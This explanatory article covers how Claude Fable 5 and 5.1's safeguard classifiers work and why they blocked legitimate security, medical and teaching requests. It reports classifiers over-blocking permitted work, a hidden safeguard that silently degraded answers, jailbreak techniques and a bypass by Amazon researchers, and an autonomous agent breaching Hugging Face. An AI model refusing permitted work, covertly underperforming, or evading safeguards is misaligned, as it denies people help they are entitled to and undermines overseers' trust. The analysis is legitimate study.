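# How Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards came to block fewer legitimate requests

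## What are Fable 5.1's safeguards, and what is a false positive?

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and a related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also said that its cybersecurity safeguards would interrupt people less. In Claude Code, its programming tool, they would intervene about 60% less per session on average than with the earlier Fable 5, according to a passage of the launch post that Logan Kelly quotes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell.

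Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. Fable 5, released in June 2026, was the first model of the company's most capable class to be available to the general public. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page now presents a newer version. These models are very good at programming, which also lets them find weaknesses in other people's programs and write code that attacks them. In one test on a stripped-down copy of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit (code that turns a flaw into a break-in) in 245 of 250 attempts.

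That figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release. It describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with identical weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a model responds. Fable 5.1 therefore has all the knowledge that Mythos 5.1 has. The two differ in the software that runs around the model, which Anthropic can rebuild without training a new model.

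The most important part of that software is a set of safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Each such stop is called an intervention, whether or not it was justified. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic listed three areas that the classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, restricts who may use what, and looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. But the interventions that programmers complained about came mostly from the cyber classifiers, and the System Card describes the cyber system in the most detail.

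### One request, step by step

Suppose a user gives Fable 5.1 a compiled program, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships, and asks it to find a security flaw. Anthropic wants its safeguards to block this request because it reasons that people who look for flaws without the source code are more often attackers.

As Fable 5.1 processes the request, it computes long lists of numbers at every layer of its network. These are its activations. A probe, which is a very small classifier, takes the activations as input and turns them into a score. It does this for all traffic, including the vast majority that has nothing to do with security. Anthropic modeled the cyber system on a design for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and there the probe is about as simple as a classifier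 can be:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

ψ is the activations, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange on to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic has trained for this one job. This classifier works on the text of the conversation and produces a score of its own. The probe's score still counts, though, because the system combines the two. In the weapons design, Cunningham and colleagues set the formula at

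z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

where each z is a raw score before σ converts it into a probability. To take invented numbers, a probe score of 2 (suspicious) and a classifier score of −3 (fairly sure that all is well) give 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With the threshold at zero, the request goes through. Had the classifier returned −2, the sum would have been +0.20 and the system would have blocked it. In its account of the cyber system Anthropic says only that the classifier decides in combination with the probe's verdict, and gives no weights.

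Our user's request to find a flaw in a compiled program should end up above the threshold. On most interfaces, instead of refusing, the system then passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls this fallback. When it launched Fable 5, the company argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than no answer, and it promised to notify users each time fallback occurs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the biology classifiers also use fallback, but to Claude Opus 5.

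Fallback also simplifies Anthropic's argument about risk. The cyber classifiers fired consistently across all of the company's tests of offensive capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on them, and Anthropic concluded that the public version adds nothing to what attackers could already get from the older model. Because of fallback, a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer, but a weaker one than Fable 5.1 would have given, which can matter a good deal in the middle of a long task.

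In the weapons version, the probe looks for signs of harm, and Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI systems that first filter by topic. Anthropic describes the cyber probe on Fable 5.1 as escalating whatever it flags as "cyber related", which sounds closer to a topic filter. If that wording is exact, a good deal of ordinary security work reaches the second stage, and whether a harmless request is allowed depends heavily on how well the second classifier can tell defense from attack.

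### How Anthropic trains a classifier

The method goes back to January 2025, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a dangerous field, so a person without expertise could use it to get through a long technical process.

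Training begins with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. (Anthropic also uses the word for a different document, which sets out how Claude itself should behave.) In the chemical weapons version, the rules for harmful content cover purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The rules for harmless content cover things like explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications.

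A language model without safety training then writes thousands of example requests across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. For automated red teaming, Anthropic gives a model descriptions of known attacks and prompts it to generate new ones, including attacks spread over many turns of conversation. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless exchanges bought from contractors, then train a language model on the whole collection to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

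To build the data for its cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and then added attacks from its automated red teamers in repeated rounds. It weighted the data toward long, multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself, because it expects large-scale abuse there. This probably causes some false positives, since paying programmers also use Fable 5.1 for long, multi-step tasks.

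How often a classifier wrongly flags harmless content depends heavily on the constitution's rules for such content and on the threshold. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested against human attackers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. They had built it to be robust, without trying to make it usable. They then wrote many more rules for harmless content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data further. With the same list of weapons topics, the improved method reduced false positives to about 1.74% of traffic. A version with a different constitution, covering only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. This version still blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

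The figure of 0.38 points rests on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to roughly 19 extra refusals.

### Why there are two stages

In the 2025 system, one classifier read every request and another read every answer, with no first stage that used less compute. Together they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Neither saw the whole conversation, and attackers learned to exploit this. They hid a question in scattered pieces of computer code, or had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request.

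Cunningham and colleagues closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the request. In tests with human attackers, serious breaches fell from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but the safeguards required 50% more computation.

A cascade of two classifiers reduces this cost. A smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes only what looks suspicious, about 10% in this version, to the expensive classifier. If a single classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the user loses the answer, but in a cascade the second classifier checks the request again and can clear it without the user noticing. Anthropic can therefore set the first classifier to flag requests more readily.

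Even the small first classifier accounted for roughly 77% of the cascade's total computation, because it had to run on all traffic. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the main model computes anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, the researchers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

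A probe alone would make a poor safeguard because it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the Haiku-sized classifier, though it was nearly as good at catching jailbreaks. But a probe makes different mistakes from a classifier that works on text, so combining their scores works better than using either one alone. Another reason Anthropic gives for keeping the probe's score in the final decision is that attackers can disguise text fairly easily but have much less control over the model's internal numbers.

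The researchers also trained the probe to avoid false alarms. When a system checks an answer as the model writes it, one flag cuts off the rest, so a single odd word could ruin a harmless reply. They therefore averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens during training. They also gave each position a weight that grows exponentially with its averaged score, so training penalizes confident false alarms especially heavily. If a text starts out harmless and later turns harmful, training barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless.

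The four systems compare as follows. All of them covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the refusal rates refer to real traffic.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (older design = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
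| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row describes the design that Fable 5.1's cyber system follows. The researchers ran this design for a month, starting in December 2025, on the traffic of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the final decision flagged 5 (0.05%), which would have been blocked. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says that the design adds roughly 1% to computation, down from 23.7%, and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%.

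The efficiency gain is well supported, but the 87% figure overstates the drop in refusals. It compares the new design's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper, which came from different classifiers and a different sample of traffic. When the same researchers rebuilt the older design and measured it alongside the new one, it refused 0.073%, which makes the improvement about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% is also not strictly a rate of refusing harmless queries, because it counts every flagged exchange, including any that were correctly flagged.

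These rates also don't carry over to cybersecurity. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents at work, but programmers write about passwords, permissions, memory errors and network traffic all the time, in the same words an attacker would use. This makes it much harder for a classifier with the same design and quality of training to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones.

### What the cyber classifiers should block

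Whether an intervention is a mistake depends on what Anthropic wanted the classifier to do. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. Much of this work is dual use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate purposes and for causing harm.

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system through its computers | Block |
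| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, i.e. breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points; developing exploits | Block for the general public |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified; analyzing logs for signs of an attack | Allow |

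Anthropic puts an activity in the first category if it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. It concedes that the distinction is not clear-cut, because defenders also practice evading detection or moving data out of a network, and it says it may add or remove items.

High-risk dual use is a difficult category because it includes the daily work of legitimate security professionals. According to Anthropic, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authority, and a classifier has little way to determine either. A security tester with a signed contract and an attacker can send the same request. Anthropic therefore blocks both on the public model and gives verified professionals access to less restricted versions through a separate route.

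Looking for vulnerabilities falls between the categories, and Anthropic has changed which searches it allows. For Fable 5, it tried to separate flaws that other widely available models could find from those that only a top expert would spot. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but its safeguards still block searches of compiled programs.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an intervention on a request that Anthropic did not intend the safeguard to block (the System Card's wording is "uses the classifier is not intended to block"). A false negative is a request that the safeguard should have blocked but didn't. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches.

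Suppose that a classifier receives 10,000 requests in a day and should block 100 of them.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be blocked | 95 | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Should be allowed | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is 95 out of 100, or 95%, and the false positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. But 99 of the safeguard's 194 interventions, slightly more than half, affect harmless requests. This happens because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate produces many false positives. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, about nine in ten interventions by the same classifier would be false positives.

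The question "how often does it block harmless requests?" can therefore be answered with the share of harmless requests that were blocked (1% here), the share of interventions that were wrong (51%), or the share of all traffic blocked for any reason (1.94%). If a company reports a fall in one of these, the others may not have fallen by the same amount.

Whether a block counts as a false positive also depends on the rule the classifier enforces. It is a false positive when the classifier stops a programmer from repairing a known bug, but not when it stops a penetration tester with a contract, because then the classifier is working as intended, however legitimate the tester's work is. Users experience both as over-blocking. Anthropic can reduce the first kind by building a better classifier, but it can reduce the second only by changing the rule or finding out who is asking.

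### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that reach a chosen threshold. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, June 30, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin.

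In the invented example, widening the margin might catch four more harmful requests (99 instead of 95) but block 198 more harmless ones (297 instead of 99). With ransomware at stake, some people would gladly accept that trade, while others would point out that the four harmful requests might not have led to any harm.

The margin also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. An attacker who makes a request look slightly more innocent than it is may only get material in the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic said most of the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June were of this kind, and argued that the real concern is techniques that unlock a wide range of attacks.

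Anthropic can reduce false positives in two ways. It can raise the classifier's threshold, which narrows the safety margin and lets more harmful requests through unless the margin contained none. Or it can train a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, so that catching 99 harmful requests produces, say, 99 false positives instead of 297. A user who sees fewer interventions can't tell which change Anthropic made. Anthropic says it has kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, while the updated classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more readily than Opus 5's classifiers.

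Anthropic blocks the requests in the margin on purpose but still calls those blocks false positives. This is consistent if "intended" refers to the four categories and not to the threshold. Anthropic wants to allow benign work, so a block on it is an error, even though the company accepted that error in advance. Whether a block on low-risk dual use is also an error is unclear, because Anthropic says in the same paragraph that it expects to allow many such requests and to block a large fraction of them.

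The list classes as benign "malware reverse engineering", which means taking a malicious program apart to see how it works. But on a support page for its generally available models, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and advises professionals to apply for verified access.

### A block is not a refusal

A refusal by Claude and a block by a classifier have different causes, and a remedy for one does not help with the other. People often say that "Claude refused" even when a classifier stopped it.

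When Fable 5.1 refuses a request, it writes the refusal itself, as a result of its training, and it can refuse only part of the request. In one of Anthropic's tests, it declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but then described how to make an injection safer. A classifier is separate from the model. It stops the response rather than writing a more careful answer or leaving out the dangerous part, and the fallback model takes over if there is one.

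Anthropic measures the model's own refusals with the extra safeguards switched off. The test requests touch sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, and they cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when used directly through the programming interface, and 0.34% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation. Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59%, respectively. The instructions also made Fable 5.1 more careful with harmful requests, raising its rate of harmless responses to them from 94.67% to 99.53%.

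So Fable 5 itself rarely refused legitimate requests, at least on single questions of this type, and the classifiers must have been the main cause of the complaints about blocked work. But the 0.34% isn't comparable to a block rate from Claude Code, because the test consists of isolated questions on subjects such as drugs or violence, while a coding session runs through hundreds of steps, any of which can trigger a cyber classifier.

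Users can usually tell the two apart, because a fallback comes with a notice. In a June statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said that developers who connect their own software to the model would receive a reason for the refusal when a request was flagged. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules.

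## Why did Fable 5 launch with safeguards that blocked harmless requests?

Anthropic knew before it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 that the classifiers would block many harmless requests. It released the model anyway because more precise classifiers would have taken longer to build. Within three weeks it made two changes that were likely to block more harmless requests, one after an outcry over a hidden safeguard and the other after a US government order took the model offline.

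The caution goes back to April, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, to a small group of organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release, but hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version came less than three months later. In the final month, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

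### The launch settings

Anthropic announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and it wrote in August that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. Its older classifiers, which look for a narrow set of questions about weapons, stayed in place, so the new classifiers mostly caught requests that earlier Claude models would have answered.

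The cybersecurity classifiers covered writing exploits and other offensive work, such as scouting a network or moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic set a much larger safety margin around all this than at any earlier launch. When a request was blocked, developers who had connected their own software to the model got no substitute answer unless they had set up a fallback.

Anthropic said in the Fable 5 system card that it had put robustness and coverage first so it could launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. A broad filter is quicker to build because it has fewer distinctions to learn. If a classifier blocks nearly all of biology, it doesn't have to be trained to tell vaccine research from weapons research, and an attacker gains little by disguising weapons research as vaccine research. A narrow filter needs detailed rules for what to allow, new training data, and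 fresh tests against jailbreaks. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much more progress on the safeguards would have delayed the launch by "weeks or months". This is plausible, since its first big revision of the biology classifier came 59 days after launch.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that without Fable, users would have had Opus all of the time, not an unrestricted Mythos. On this view, a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had waited, and everybody else got a better model sooner. Whether Anthropic struck the right balance is a separate question, and it also had commercial reasons to hurry. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Dianne Na Penn,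 who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company recognized that some benign requests would be blocked at first, but wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct interventions and false positives, so false positives occurred in less than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic did not say how much less. A large part of the interventions were probably mistakes, since attackers are rare and the safety margin was so wide.

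A rate per session is also very different from a rate per request. Suppose a session has 50 exchanges and the classifiers flag one exchange in 1,000 at random. The chance of a session having no flags is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, so about 5% of sessions contain an intervention even though only 0.1% of exchanges do. And a session with one fallback counts the same as a session with twenty.

The average also hides how unevenly fallbacks affect users. If, using invented numbers again, 3% of sessions involve biology and all of them trigger a fallback, while 1% of the other sessions do, the overall rate is just under 4%. Anthropic could truthfully report "less than 5%" even if a biologist got Opus 4.8 every time.

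Anthropic took the figure from what it called early data and published it on launch day, before the general public had used the model much. The figure also predates the two changes in June and July.

### The evidence of danger

The case for strict settings was strongest in cybersecurity. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the safeguards off. Opus 4.8 handles the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag, so the capability gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is roughly what the classifiers keep from an attacker.

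| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a short description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and crash it | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Turn such a flaw into the power to write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Complete the steps toward taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine (average share completed) | 78% | 40% |
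| Firefox 147 | Write a full working exploit for the browser's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gap is small for reproducing known flaws and very large for turning flaws into attacks. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely got further. These results are a good reason to withhold exploit development from the public, but a weaker reason to block the search for flaws, since Opus 4.8 was already fairly good at finding them and anyone could use it.

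The tests also left out some of the defenses a real attacker would face. The Firefox test, for example, ran without the sandbox that normally isolates web content from the rest of the computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks it already had access to. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its safety framework's two cyber risk tiers, and said it chose to add the blocking safeguards because the test results were so strong.

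With Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A programmer whose legitimate work resembled an attack could also expect to be blocked, often well into a task.

Anthropic said it extended its biology safeguards beyond a narrow list of weapons questions because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at real laboratory science. The launch post gave an example involving adeno-associated viruses, which are harmless and carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models predicted which altered virus shells would still assemble, and by reasoning alone they did better than specialized protein-analysis software. This is a weaker reason for new restrictions on Fable 5 than it looks, because Anthropic reported in the system card that every Claude model tested since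 Sonnet 4.6 had also beaten that software. Mythos 5 stood out mainly because its results held steady when the researchers supplied potentially misleading training data, while the other models did worse.

A design exercise provided stronger evidence. Six PhD biologists, three of them general microbiologists and three specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imagined engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model. But there were only six teams, none of them worked without the model, and the time saved is the graders' guess.

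Anthropic's policy distinguishes between helping people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons and replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as capable of the first. It concluded that the model fell short of the second, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The model still had few original ideas, sometimes invented citations and data, and continued with plans after noticing their flaws. In a trial in which five teams drew up catastrophic scenarios, every plan had critical gaps when scrutinized.

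The broad biology classifiers were a response to this near miss. A list of forbidden topics can cover known weapons, but research toward a new one may look like ordinary science until late in the process. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Similarly, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

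The evidence on chemistry was more limited. Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and found that the model helped significantly. Expert testers rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, but it made arithmetic errors and couldn't reliably write or check molecular notation. In its launch post, Anthropic used only biological examples to defend the joint restriction on biology and chemistry. For distillation, it offered no capability test and instead argued that competitors could copy Fable 5's abilities into models without safeguards.

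### A safeguard that users could not see

Users saw a notice when the cyber or biology classifiers acted on a request. Anthropic described another safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It targeted requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building systems for the first stage of training or designing specialized chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but deliberately less well, and users would get no notice.

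Anthropic has since removed the original passage, but Willison (2026) preserved it. The passage named three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model processes it, adding numbers ("steering vectors") to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small number of the model's weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

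Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. It admitted that it was uncertain how severe this risk was, and its capability evidence suggested less reason for concern. In the same document, it concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A model can help a competitor a good deal without meeting either threshold, but Mowshowitz still saw a tension between these findings and Anthropic's worry.

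Critics objected within hours, many of them to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why AI research didn't get a visible filter too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that critics also worried about academic work, because a researcher who measured a poor result couldn't tell whether the model was bad at the task or the safeguard had interfered.

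Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told followers that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy lent weight to the claim that AI safety is hype that helps companies justify monopolies. Goldman also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, who expected the policy to hurt people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had described a much narrower target, but nobody outside the company could check this because the safeguard was hidden.

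Late on June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. On June 11, it rewrote the passage in the system card to match. The change addressed the secrecy but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop entirely.

The change led to more false positives. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be aimed more narrowly and produces very few false positives. An attacker who sees a fallback notice knows that the last wording failed and can rephrase until no notice appears. To prevent this, the developer has to block similar wordings as well, including ones that are more innocent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might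 see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning but still thought hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake. Even if it affected only 0.03% of queries, he thought, many more users would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, and a visible filter that fired ten times as often would do less damage. Anthropic removed the 0.03% estimate from the amended passage without replacing it, so it is unknown how much more often the visible filter fired. The same reasoning probably also partly explains why the cyber and biology classifiers, which had been visible from the start, were so broad.

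### The suspension and the July 1 classifier

On Friday, June 12, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

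Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities.

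Anthropic also cited many users' complaints that its safeguards were too broad as evidence that they were strong. Three days earlier, it had treated that breadth as a shortcoming it meant to fix. The complaints are poor evidence of protection, since a classifier can block thousands of harmless requests and still miss a harmful one.

On June 26 the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

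Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional cyber classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close collaboration with the government. The classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so comparing it with the extra false positives can't show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

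Anthropic said the technique had only opened up routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The new classifier therefore protected part of that margin, but it also interrupted programmers more often. This is not surprising, since debugging also involves reading code to find out what is wrong with it. Anthropic may have had little choice if it wanted to bring the model back, although it doesn't say so. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that within days of the model's return some users were reporting worse performance.

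## Which legitimate uses were blocked?

Nearly all the complaints from named users date from the three days between Fable 5's launch on June 9 and its suspension on June 12, so they concern the launch classifiers, not the stricter cyber classifier that Anthropic added on July 1. Anthropic published its list of what the cyber classifiers should block only after the model's return. Applying that list to the June cases involves some hindsight, but it is the best standard available for distinguishing mistaken blocks from intended ones.

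### Security work

Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) collected this and similar complaints for TechCrunch the day after the launch, in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*. Matt Suiche, who works at the AI security startup Tolmo, said that asking for secure code triggered a downgrade because the system treated good programming practice as security work. Another researcher wrote on X that even asking for a code review triggered the safeguards.

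Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so blocking it was an error by Anthropic's standard. The list also covers news and high-level descriptions of cyber activity, so blocking a typical security blog post was an error too, though blocking a post containing a working exploit might not have been.

It is harder to tell whether blocking a code review was a mistake. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to help defenders scan their own code but not to find the flaws that only a top expert would spot, and nobody knows before a review which kind of flaw a program contains. The critical essay *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) mentions a developer who was blocked while auditing their own code, but Anthropic may well have designed the rule to block such requests.

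Suiche guessed that the safeguards were "keyword based". A small test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some reason to doubt this. It included 15 exam questions on computer security, which almost inevitably use the field's vocabulary, and Fable 5 answered all of them. The cyber classifiers may respond more to practical work on code than to talk about security. That would fit their training data, in which Anthropic emphasized long, multi-step tasks. But with only 15 questions, a classifier that blocked one in ten would still let all of them through about a fifth of the time.

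The best-known case of blocked incident response may not involve Fable 5. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spent a weekend moving between groups of servers. The company's responders wanted to use language models to reconstruct the timeline from the agent's log of more than 17,000 events and to separate real damage from decoys.

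Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the first models its incident responders tried blocked their work. The responders had to submit real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards couldn't tell them from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the incident log from leaving the company.

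Hugging Face identified the models that blocked its requests only as "frontier models behind commercial APIs", and *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes them only as US models. Fable 5 was available again by then and could have been one of them, but neither account names it. If it was, the block was an error, because Anthropic's benign list includes both log analysis and incident response. The requests were probably blocked because they were full of real attack material. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but it did not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

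### Medical, health and teaching questions

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote on X that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk (Claburn, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, The Register, 2026). A journalist for Business Insider then asked Claude how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what the different types of cancer are. Claude switched to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice that the safeguards flag "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and may also catch safe content (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026).

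In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, also complained that the filters often blocked medical questions. Silicon Canals pointed out that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without handing over to a weaker model. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" led to a downgrade one day but a normal answer soon afterwards.

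The June test shows that these were not just odd cases. It used 120 multiple-choice questions, the first 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for language models. Each question ran in a separate Claude Code session with the instruction to reply with only a letter.

| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
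| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, so Fable 5's safeguards caused the blocks, not the test software. The blocked questions included one on natural selection in giraffes, one on how infrared light helps chemists identify molecules, and one on how quickly muscles recover a certain compound after hard exercise.

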